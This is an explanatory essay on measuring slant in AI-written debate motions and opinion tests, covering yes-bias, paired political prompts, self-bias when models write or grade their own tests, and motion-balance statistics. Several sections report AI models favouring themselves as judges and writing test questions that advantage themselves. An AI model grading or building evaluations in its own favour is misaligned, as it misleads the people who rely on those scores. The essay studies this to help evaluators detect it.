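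A forced choice can make a yes-bias matter more. Suppose a model has opinions on 40 of 100 motions, split evenly between hope and gloom, and none on the other 60. With a neutral option, it can skip those 60, and 50% of its remaining answers are hopeful. Without one, it might say yes to 80% of the 60. If 80% of those motions are worded hopefully, 68% of its answers to them are hopeful, which raises its overall share to 61%. This yes-bias is stronger than saying yes 60% of the time, but it is plausible if models rely on habit mainly when they are unsure.

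Another remedy is to have models answer on a scale. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) let models answer the Political Compass with any number from −10 to +10, so that zero could mean neutral. They report that this generally produced milder answers than a list of options. Rewording the questions still moved the answers by up to 2.2 points on average, depending on the model and language. A scale doesn't remove yes-bias either. OptimismBench used one from 0 to 100, and most models' answers still added up to more than 100.

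Counting agreements also ignores the strength of each answer, which can hide most of a change in a model's responses. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it chose a "strongly" option fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of its answers on the economic left fell only from 71% to 64%.

### Paired prompts

AI developers now test for political bias largely with sets of opposed prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics across nine types of task. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two responses and rates either one as better or both as similarly helpful. The tested model's score is the percentage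 of pairs rated similarly helpful.

Each pair has one prompt from each side, so a habit of complying with requests can't be mistaken for a political opinion. A model that helps both sides equally gets a high score, whatever it would say if asked how it would vote. The score measures how often the two responses differ in quality, so a low score by itself doesn't show which party got the better essays.

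Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet on 92% of a sample of responses, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Since most pairs count as even-handed, two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports an agreement score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response was neutral and pleasant but didn't do what the prompt asked.

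The technical description credits seven people with the dataset, but neither it nor the announcement explains whether they wrote the prompts or had a model write them. If a model wrote them, it chose which two positions would represent each of the 150 topics. Other researchers extended the set for *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on making models more even-handed. They generated 3,240 new pairs from Anthropic's 60 broad categories and nine task types, or six per combination if spread evenly.

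OpenAI published its test a month before Anthropic's. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 grades the responses for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI doesn't state who or what wrote the questions either.

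### Opposed prompts that aren't opposites

Pairing works best when the two prompts differ only in their politics, but they rarely do. In one of OpenAI's examples, the mildly liberal question is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and the conservative counterpart is about the biggest costs of an open border. A fair model could answer these quite differently, because the first is about people's motives and the second is about a policy's effects.

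OpenAI found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. The models might be more easily swayed by liberal wording, or the liberal questions might be more provocative. The charged liberal question about the border mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion, and no one can make two such questions equally provocative by judgment alone.

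Neither company answers this objection directly. Both say they wanted realistic prompts, and Anthropic adds that its set includes the ways users with different political leanings might ask for help. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to test whether a chatbot serves its users equally well, because liberals and conservatives often ask different questions, and the exact reverse of one side's question may be something nobody would ask. The defence is weaker if the aim is to measure a model's leanings, because the result then depends on how well someone matched the prompts. Poor matching affects comparisons between models less. Llama 4 and Gemini answered the same pairs, so badly matched prompts are unlikely to explain a gap of 31 points, though the companies' different default instructions might explain some of it.

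Requesting both a positive and a negative text about each subject can reduce the problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does this for pairs of subjects with similar roles in politics, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. A model that writes enthusiastically about everything would praise both presidents warmly and criticise both mildly, which is easy to tell apart from favouring one of them. But some differences between the texts may be accurate, because the presidents had different records.

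*Poli-Bias* (2026) pairs legally equivalent scenarios that involve different countries, and uses control pairs to measure how much a model's answers vary anyway. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models had the largest gaps between the main pairs and the controls, partly because they sometimes refused to accept a scenario's premise for one country but not for the other. This happened in 22.3% of the main pairs for one model and 14.2% for the other, compared with at most 2.8% for the rest of the models tested. A simple count of yeses and noes would have had to leave those answers out or treat them as disagreement.

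## Whether a model scores better on questions it wrote

Suppose model A writes 100 motions and then debates model B on all of them, swapping sides each time. A wins 55% of its debates as PRO and 55% as CON, but only 50% on motions written by other models. A's motions favour A without favouring either side, perhaps because A chose subjects it can argue well. Self-bias is the amount by which a model scores better on a test it made than on tests made by others.

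Swapping sides gives each debater the advantage of a slanted motion once, but it doesn't reduce self-bias, because the model that wrote the motion has an advantage on both sides. A set of motions can have either bias without the other. If a generator always makes PRO the hopeful side but never competes in the tournament, its motions are slanted but can't produce self-bias.

No debate benchmark appears to have published its results broken down by who wrote the motions. The available measurements come from translation, mathematics, multiple-choice exams and computer code.

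### Three models that wrote and graded translation tests

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

Xu and colleagues converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks. Their definition of self-bias is:

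self-bias = (model's average rank on its own test) − (model's average rank on the other models' tests)

A negative number means that the model did better on its own test. The average ranks were:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

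Claude averaged 1.123 on its own test and 1.673 on the other two, so its self-bias was −0.550. Gemini's was −0.261 and GPT-4.1's was −0.294.

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias overrides the ranking that the other models agree on. That is clearly true of Claude, which came last on both of the other tests, but it may not be true of Gemini. If we ignore each model's rank on its own test, Gemini comes first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third, so Gemini may have deserved first place on its own test.

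The definition also doesn't account for ties. Without ties, the three ranks on a text would average 2, but they average between 1.36 and 1.50, so many translations must have tied and shared the better rank. More ties on a test improve every model's rank, including that of the model that wrote it. We can correct for this by comparing a model's lead over each of the other two on its own test with its lead or deficit on tests that neither of them wrote. The figures become about −0.16 for Gemini, −0.43 for GPT-4.1 and −0.51 for Claude, so all three models still did better on their own tests.

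### Writing the test and grading it

These figures may combine two advantages, since each model both wrote its test and graded it. To separate them, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation-rating program unrelated to the three models. In another experiment, the models graded translations of texts written by people.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
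|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Wrote and graded the test | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Graded human-written texts only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

Taking the grading away from the author left about half of Gemini's self-bias, four fifths of GPT-4.1's and a sixth of Claude's.

Xu and colleagues put asterisks on the three figures for writing and grading together to mark that each shows significantly more bias than the same model's figure for writing alone. The asterisks don't show whether the figures for writing alone differ significantly from zero, so Claude's −0.093 could be chance.

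Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound. Adding grading to writing increased the bias in all three models. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only graded human-written texts than when they did both jobs, which would be strange if the two biases added up. They caution that the last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because the human-written texts were different texts.

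Self-bias mattered less in ranking models that hadn't written any of the tests. On Bemba, all three test-writing models ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. This result is more relevant to a debate benchmark whose generator doesn't compete, although those three models also differed more in quality than the test writers did.

### Why the effect is largest in low-resource languages

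Models have little text to learn from in low-resource languages such as Bemba, Aymara and Luo. Xu and colleagues argue that a model writing in such a language falls back on a few familiar phrases, which makes its texts distinctive. It may then translate those texts better than other models do.

About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba contained ten or more repeated four-word sequences, compared with about 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When it translated the text into English, it replaced the repetition with a coherent phrase, "carrying out various other activities".

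That example suggests that a model can repair its own broken texts, but the evidence is weak. The published percentages imply that Gemini left the repetition in 47 of its 52 broken Aymara texts, while GPT-4.1 and Claude each left it in 49 of them. Such repairs also cannot explain Claude's self-bias, because none of Claude's texts were broken in this way.

A better test compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts with its 50 least repetitive, scored with MetricX-QE. From the most to the least repetitive texts, self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, while Claude's went from −0.205 to +0.045. Repetitive writing therefore seems to account for some of the advantage, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept most of theirs on the more varied texts.

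When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, writing the test gave them almost no advantage (+0.02 for Gemini, +0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.08 for Claude). Of the translation experiments, this setup is the closest to a generator that writes English motions for someone else to judge. But reversing the direction of translation also changed the language of the answers, so the fluent English may not be what removed the bias.

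### Open-ended questions in English

Xu and colleagues also tried a task modelled on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Each model wrote open-ended prompts, and all three models answered them. The model that wrote a prompt then graded the answers to it, instead of relying on the website's human votes.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
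|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | +0.005 |
| Korean | +0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

The paper describes self-bias as near zero in English and Korean. That fits the results for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias is about −0.2 in all three languages.

Ties may explain part of the exception. Gemini and Claude also ranked better on GPT-4.1's English test than on the other two tests, by 0.122 and 0.107 respectively, so every model that took the test got more than half of GPT-4.1's apparent advantage. The same correction as before changes the three English figures to about −0.04 for Gemini, −0.05 for GPT-4.1 and −0.13 for Claude. These figures are small and include any bias from grading.

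A result near zero can also mean that the grades were too close to the maximum for bias to show. When the models translated Chinese into English, every average score on Gemini's and GPT-4.1's tests was at least 5.98 out of 6. Xu and colleagues concentrated on low-resource languages for this reason. If the English answers to the open-ended prompts also got nearly perfect grades, ties could have hidden a real advantage. A debate judge usually has to pick a winner, so an advantage too small to change a grade from 5 to 6 might still decide a close debate.

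### Wrong answer keys

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with correct answers. Seven models generated tests of mathematics and language understanding, and the researchers compared the results with two tests made by people, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The generated tests could be easier or harder than the human ones, so Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

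relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-made test

For example, if a model gets 66% on its own test and the average is 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it gets the average score on the human-made test, its relative score there is 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10. A positive number here favours the model that wrote the test, whereas in the translation experiments a negative one did.

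Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If average accuracy were 60%, these would equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Some models did worse on generated tests, whichever model wrote them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that these models had already seen questions from the human-made tests and so scored higher on them. A detection method flagged two of the seven models for contamination in mathematics and four in language understanding. Contamination hides some of the self-bias in the flagged models and exaggerates it in the others, which look weak on the human-made tests next to models that had already seen the questions. The averages are reported to three decimal places, but contamination makes them less certain than that precision implies.

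Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human questions with the model's answer key | 0.0921 (67%) | 0.0545 (80%) |
| Choice of domain | The model's questions, with new wording and a new key | 0.0247 (18%) | 0.0077 (11%) |
| Style | Human questions reworded by the model, with the human key | 0.0205 (15%) | 0.0061 (9%) |

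Each percentage is one cause's share of the sum of all three, which is larger than the total self-bias. In mathematics, the causes add up to 0.137, while the measured total is 0.103. The causes probably overlap, so their order is more informative than their exact shares.

People were supposed to write the new wording and answer keys in the second row, but that would have been too expensive, so OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them instead. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If they share some of o3-mini's errors or habits of phrasing, part of what counts as domain may actually come from wrong answer keys or style.

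A wrong answer key helps the model that wrote it because models tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose a model writes a question about conditional probability and records a wrong answer as the correct one. If it makes the same mistake when it takes the test, it gets the point, while a model that answers correctly doesn't. According to o3-mini, about 12% of the answers in the generated keys were wrong.

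Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average, models score at least as well with their own answer keys as with keys written by a randomly chosen model from the group. For example, suppose two models answer a question with two possible answers, A and B. Model 1 picks A 90% of the time, model 2 picks it 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent.

- If model 1 writes the key and then answers, the two match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
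- If model 2 does both, they match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.
- If one model writes the key and the other answers, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The models average 67% with their own answer keys and 58% when they exchange keys. Whichever answer is correct, this gap is half the sum of the squared differences between the models' probabilities, ½(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.09. It can't be negative because squares can't be negative.

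However, the guarantee applies only to the average. Model 2 scores 52% with its own answer key and 58% with model 1's, so it would score higher if model 1 wrote the test.

### Questions with answers that a computer can check

Another way to avoid wrong answer keys is to ask questions that a computer can answer with certainty. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had six models write short programs and ask each other what the programs would output. Running each program gave the correct answer. The prompts rewarded models for writing valid questions and for answering correctly, and were meant to encourage each model to write questions that it could answer but its rivals could not.

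GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 started with questions that were too easy for themselves, while the other three models started with questions they couldn't answer. Most of the six got closer to the right difficulty over 50 rounds.

Gould and colleagues then kept a question only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, relative to their rivals, on the ones they had written themselves, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. Haiku 3.5 had no questions left. The researchers conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves.

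But the filter would produce much the same result even if the models had no such ability. Suppose six equally skilled models each know the answers to a random half of all questions. Dropping the questions that the author gets wrong leaves the author with 100% and everyone else with about 50%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the filter than about the effect of writing the questions. A similar filter could easily end up in a debate benchmark. A developer might tell a generator to discard any motion for which it can't think of good arguments on both sides. That is a sensible way to avoid one-sided motions, but it would also remove the subjects on which the generator is weakest.

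The translation experiments hint at the same problem. When Xu and colleagues asked models to write a translation along with each text, instead of the text alone, the models' translations of the resulting texts scored better. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The researchers think a model avoids writing what it can't translate. A generator that has to supply sample arguments with each motion might likewise avoid motions it can't argue.

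### Judges instead of answer keys

A debate motion has no answer key, so the largest cause that Yuan and colleagues found can't affect a debate in the same way. The judge is the nearest equivalent, because it decides who gets the point. If the model that wrote the motions also judges the debates, its judging errors might help a competing copy of itself.

Writing the motion wouldn't help a model through the judge's opinion of it, because the debaters swap sides and each gets a turn on the side the judge prefers. A wrong answer key favours the model that wrote it because there is no such swap to cancel the error.

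Shared blind spots are harder to cancel, because if the judge and the copy of it that is debating both miss the same flaw in an argument, the judge won't penalise the copy for it on either side. The judge might also prefer its copy's style. But neither effect depends on who wrote the motion, since the judge would have the same blind spots and preferences if a person had written it. An organiser could fix both problems by changing the judge and keeping the motions.

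How much models favour themselves as judges seems to vary widely. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, has three judges, two of which also compete. It measures self-preference by comparing the margin by which a judge scores itself above the other models with the margin the other judges give it, so that neither strictness nor being the best model counts as bias. Grok 4.5 favoured itself by 0.11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.83, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second out of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Preventing a model from judging itself may therefore not remove the bias if it can still judge a closely related model.

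A small pilot for *HumorRank* (2026), a contest in which models write jokes, had a more extreme result. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged their own jokes the winner in 87.5% of comparisons, or 35 out of 40 (eight opponents on each of five headlines). This figure isn't adjusted for joke quality, so a judge's jokes may really have been better, although the two models can't both have been the best.

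*VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in simulated crimes, found no self-preference. Four judges scored the same 374 turns. Only one, Doubao 1.6, was scoring its own model, and it raised that model's score 0.8 percentage points less than the other judges did. The results don't contradict each other because the tasks are so different, but they make it hard to predict what a debate judge would do.

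The simplest precaution is to use judges that don't compete. In *LivingArena* (2026), ten models question each other in pairs while three outside models judge. One model answers the other's questions, and then they swap roles, so writing the questions doesn't give either model an easier test.

### How much could be left in a debate

If the generator doesn't judge, its remaining advantages are its choice of subject and its style. Yuan and colleagues found both to be small, together coming to 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. The average win rate in a debate tournament is 50%, so advantages of the same relative size would raise a model's win rate on motions it wrote to about 52.3% or 50.7%.

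This is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether an advantage in accuracy would carry over to persuasion, but it shows why self-bias could go unnoticed. To detect a difference of 2.3 points, with a standard error half that size, an organiser would need roughly 3,900 debates on motions the model wrote and another 3,900 on motions it did not write. The June 2026 snapshot of the LLM Debate Benchmark has 3,138 debates across all its models.

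A question's style probably matters less in debates than in exams. A model that misreads an exam question loses the point, and familiar wording might prevent the misreading. A debate motion is usually a single clear sentence, and the debaters then write thousands of words of their own.

The choice of subject might matter more. Yuan and colleagues had their models write a fixed number of questions for each subtask, such as algebra, so a model that was good at algebra couldn't fill the whole mathematics test with it. A generator asked for "an interesting debate motion" is free to choose its subject. If it wrote mostly about technology and was also unusually good at debating technology, its advantage could be much larger than 2.3 points. But this would only happen if the generator favored subjects on which it beats its rivals. Models may not be good at picking those subjects, since the models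 in SKATE had trouble judging the difficulty of their own questions even when they were rewarded for getting it right.

The closest existing test is Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *Auto-Arena* (2024). One model writes questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Two models then answer a question, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions, and a committee of five models picks the winner. The model that writes the questions also competes, although the contests have no PRO and CON sides.

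As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues didn't tell the question writer that it would compete, and they didn't ask it to write only questions that it could answer. They also kept contestants and models from the same families off the committee. They think the follow-up questions reduce any remaining advantage, because both contestants write some. Debaters can't reduce the motion writer's advantage to the same extent, because they can choose their arguments but can't change the claim.

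They report limited self-bias and a 92% rank correlation with human preferences across 15 models. The correlation is good evidence that the ranking works overall, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for the model that wrote the questions. If that model moved up two places in an otherwise perfect ranking of 15 models, the correlation would still be about 99%.

### Agreeing with one's own motions

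Self-bias could be larger when researchers use motions to measure opinions. Such a test has no judge, but the motion itself can work like an answer key. A model that writes a motion has to choose which claim to assert, and if it later has to agree or disagree with that motion, it may favor the same claim again.

Suppose a generator writes the hopeful claim 80% of the time and also takes the hopeful side 80% of the time when asked for its opinion. It will agree with its own motions 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that takes each side half the time will agree with 50% of them. A researcher who didn't know which model wrote the motions might mistake the generator's consistent preference for the hopeful side for a general tendency to agree.

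The calculation assumes that a model's choices in writing match its stated opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two when models edited social media posts. If the correlation is similar for motions, a model would agree with its own motions closer to 50% of the time. The rate could fall below 50% if the model tended to write provocative claims that it would reject when asked.

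## How to test a set of motions for slant and correct it

The cheapest test needs no debates. An organiser shuffles the generator's motions together with motions that people wrote, hides the authors, and asks at least two readers to classify each one. Readers who know that a model wrote a motion may see optimism in it because they expect to. For every motion, they record:

- whether PRO has the hopeful side, the gloomy side or neither;
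- whether PRO wants a change or defends the status quo;
- whether the motion contains a negation, such as "not" or "without".

Recording whether each motion supports change or the status quo would help to catch a slant towards rules and restrictions, like the one in Mazur's eight motions. Recording whether a motion contains a negation helps to identify those that readers could easily misclassify.

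Two readers can agree often just because most motions belong in one category. If each of them marks 80% of the motions as hopeful and the rest as gloomy, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agree on 90% of the motions, kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. A much lower kappa would probably mean the readers need a clearer definition of "hopeful" before anyone starts counting.

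The human motions serve as a baseline, since people might also give PRO the hopeful side more than half the time. The comparison works best if the generator writes about the same topics as the people did, because otherwise the topics alone could cause a difference. A second comparison could then let the generator pick its own topics, which would show how much its choice of topics adds to the slant.

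Small sets of motions are of little use for comparing a generator with human writers. If 80% of the generator's motions are hopeful and 60% of the human ones are, an organiser needs about 82 motions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The DebateBench dataset, which Tiwari and colleagues took from human tournaments, has only 32 debates. Human motions aren't neutral themselves, so a match would show only that the generator is no more slanted than the people in the sample.

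An organiser can also check the wording by training a simple classifier to predict from a motion's words whether PRO won. If the classifier beats guessing on topics it hasn't seen, the wording contains information about the result. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a similar check on *FlipAct*, a test of whether models can decide correctly when to use a tool. A classifier trained to guess the correct answer, yes or no, from the words in each question had an AUC of 0.498, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random "yes" question above a random "no" question.

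If the set contains a motion and its opposite, both have to go in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise the classifier might learn that PRO wins when a motion mentions drones, and then fail on the opposite motion, where PRO loses. FlipAct removed overlapping tools from the training data for this reason.

### Counting PRO's wins

To test whether a set of motions helps PRO win, the organiser compares PRO's share of wins with the 50% that even motions would give. An audit can't show this because it only shows what PRO has to defend. Debates with a side swap suit this test because every model argues PRO as often as CON.

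The number of debates needed depends on the size of the imbalance. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real imbalance. If PRO's true win rate is p, the number of independent debates is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

where 1.96 and 0.842 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

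| PRO's true win rate | Debates needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

The LLM Debate Benchmark has 3,138 debates, which is plenty for testing the whole set of motions but, at about 4.6 debates per motion, too few for testing each motion separately. Even if both sides had an equal chance of winning each debate, one side or the other would win all five debates on a motion 6% of the time.

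Debates on the same motion aren't fully independent, because an uneven motion affects all of them. Suppose half the motions favour PRO by 1 on the skill scale and half favour CON by 1. For estimating whether the generator tends to favour one side overall, 3,138 debates between equal models would then give about as much information as 1,780 independent ones. That is still enough to detect a PRO win rate of 55%.

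In that example, PRO's overall win rate would look fair, but the swapped pairs can reveal the uneven motions. On an even motion, model A has the same chance p of winning from either side. PRO wins both debates with probability p(1 − p), and so does CON, so the same side wins both with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%, whatever the gap in skill. If the same side wins both debates in clearly more than half of the pairs, something other than the debaters' skill is deciding the results.

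This test can miss an imbalance when the skill gap is large, because the gap pushes the share of pairs in which the same side wins both debates well below 50%. But with a skill gap of 1 and a side advantage of 2, that share would be 71%. The LLM Debate Benchmark has up to 1,569 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so it could easily detect an imbalance of that size.

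### The test in tournament software

Human tournaments already test motions one at a time. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describe how Tabbycat, a program for running debating tournaments, applies a chi-squared test to each motion. For two sides, the statistic is

(affirmative wins − negative wins)² / total debates

A fair motion's chi-squared statistic, with one degree of freedom, will exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 6.63 about 1% of the time. The debate tabulation software Tabbycat checks each motion against several cut-offs and reports the strictest one it fails.

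The *Motion Statistics* page for Penn APDA 2025, a student tournament, shows how this works with about 30 debates per motion. The government side won 7 debates and lost 25 on whether fast economic growth in poorer countries is better for animal welfare than slow growth. The statistic is (25 − 7)² / 32, or about 10.1, and Tabbycat labels the motion "imbalanced at 1% level". A motion on military AI, with 13 government wins and 19 losses, is labeled "imbalanced at 50% level". This second label is weak evidence of imbalance, since a perfectly fair motion would get it or a stricter one about half the time.

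Tabbycat rated only one of the five motions in the main rounds "probably balanced". It labelled the motions in the later knockout rounds "inconclusive" because each had at most four debates. More debates don't always settle whether a motion is balanced. At a larger tournament, the opposition won 29 of 46 debates (63%) on a foreign-aid motion, yet the motion failed the balance test only at the 10% significance level.

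Where teams can veto motions, Tabbycat also compares the two sides' vetoes, on the assumption that teams veto the motion that looks worst for their side. In the *Motion Statistics* for the 2016 Australasian championship, a motion to ban litigation funding had only five debates, too few to judge. But the teams due to defend the ban had vetoed it 27 times and their opponents 7 times, a difference large enough to fail the test at the 0.1% level.

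A motion can also look balanced by wins but slanted by vetoes. In debates on whether the state should fully compensate victims of repeat offenders, the affirmative side won nine and lost eight, but negative teams had vetoed the motion 16 times and affirmative teams only twice. The negative teams may have overestimated how hard the motion was for their side, or those most likely to lose may have vetoed it and so never debated it.

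An organiser could ask models for vetoes too, which takes one short reply instead of a whole debate. Their judgment may be poor, since the models in SKATE often misjudged the difficulty of their own questions. Another quick check comes from *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about video filmed from a person's own point of view. Before the real test, four models try to answer the questions without seeing the video, and the researchers remove questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash and at least one other model get right. An organiser could likewise show several judges only the motion, ask who will win, and review any motion on which they all agree.

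None of these tests shows why a side wins. When CON won most of their debates, Prasad and Nguyen suspected the judging or the debate format rather than the motions. An organiser can check for an effect of speaking order by counting wins by the second speaker instead of by PRO, but PRO has to speak second in some of the debates, because otherwise the second speaker is always CON. Carro and colleagues counted wins this way with 290 debates per pairing. An even contest would give the second speaker about 145 wins, and 162 or more would be significant at the 5% level.

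### Inverted pairs of motions

A PRO win rate of 50% doesn't prove that a motion's wording is fair, because two advantages can cancel each other. Suppose PRO argues that delivery drones will do more good than harm, and the judge finds that claim easier to believe than CON's. If CON always speaks last and the judge also favours the last speaker, PRO might still win half the debates.

An inverted pair of motions separates the effect of speaking first from the effect of arguing the hopeful claim. The organiser runs debates on the original motion, that drones will do more good than harm, and on its opposite, that they will do more harm than good. PRO speaks first in both, but the hopeful claim moves from PRO to CON.

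The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is PRO's win rate. This is the scale on which skills add up in the Bradley–Terry formula, and 50% corresponds to 0. Let b be the effect of being PRO and k the advantage of the original claim. If each is the same in both versions,

log-odds of PRO winning on the original = b + k

log-odds of PRO winning on the inverse = b − k

Half the sum of the two lines is b, and half their difference is k. For example, if PRO wins 60% on the original and 30% on the inverse, the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.85. Half their sum is −0.22, so being PRO is a slight handicap. Half their difference is 0.63, so the side with the hopeful claim would win about 65% of the time if being PRO made no difference.

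If b were −0.5 and k were +0.5, PRO would win 50% of debates on the original motion and 27% on the inverse, so testing only the original would miss both effects.

With 100 independent debates on each version, the standard error of both b and k in the first example is about 0.15. The claim's advantage is clear, but the handicap of being PRO could be due to chance. A benchmark with only a few debates per motion would have to combine many pairs, treating the hopeful version as the original in each so that opposite advantages don't cancel.

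Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, used the same idea to measure models' opinions. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages about whether people in short stories had acted wrongly. They asked each question with both terms, such as "wrong" and "right". Half the sum of the two results gives the model's judgment, and half the difference gives its answering habit. (The sum and difference switch roles because they counted support for the same verdict both times, instead of agreement with whatever the question named.)

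With plain yes/no questions, models were biased towards answering "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, by an average of 11 percentage points. A model therefore supported a verdict about 22 points less often when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite. A test with only one wording would have counted this bias as part of the model's opinion.

### Writing the opposite motion

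Adding "not" is the easiest way to invert a claim, but it can make the answers hard to interpret. A person who disagrees with something can answer "Do you not agree?" with either yes or no. Huang and colleagues compared the first word of each reply with the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The full sentences still matched the models' answers to other forms of the question, so the models' judgments had hardly changed.

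This problem mainly affects opinion tests, because a debater gets a side to argue and doesn't have to answer yes or no. But a judge could still misread a motion with two negatives. When reversing "more good than harm", it is safer to write "more harm than good" than "not more good than harm".

But avoiding negation doesn't remove yes-bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares 56 models' results on ordinary personality questions with their results on reversed ones. Leaving out the reversed questions that contained a negation hardly changed the correlation between the two. The researchers conclude that a general bias in how models respond explains most of the mismatch.

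The two motions should also leave as little room as possible for both to be false. *AI tutors will raise standards* and *AI tutors will lower standards* are both false if standards stay the same. CON could then win both debates by arguing that nothing will change. The calculation would correctly show that PRO was at a disadvantage, but the organiser might wrongly blame the speaking order or the judge.

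### When an advantage is deserved

The advantage k isn't necessarily a bias, because some claims are better supported than others. If PRO wins 90% of debates on whether vaccines do more good than harm and 10% on the opposite motion, b is zero and k is 2.2, but this doesn't mean that the judge unfairly favors the hopeful claim. An inverted pair shows that a claim has an advantage, but someone has to check whether the evidence justifies it.

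How to handle a deserved advantage depends on the purpose of the test. A one-sided motion is a poor way to rank debaters, even if the right side always wins, because it reveals little about either debater. The organiser can drop it or make the claim stronger until CON has a real chance. If the test is meant to measure what models or judges believe, either change would hide those beliefs. It would also be a mistake to force hopeful and gloomy claims to win equally often, since nobody knows that the evidence on these issues is equally split.

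### Reversing motions at random

The simplest way to correct a slanted set is to toss a coin for each motion and replace the motion with its opposite on heads. PRO will then have the hopeful side in about half the motions, regardless of how the generator wrote them. With 683 motions, chance would typically move that share by about two percentage points either way. An organiser who has already classified the motions can remove almost all of this variation by reversing half of the hopeful ones and half of the gloomy ones. Nobody appears to have measured how random reversal affects a debate benchmark, but in the agreement formula it eliminates the error caused by a yes-bias.

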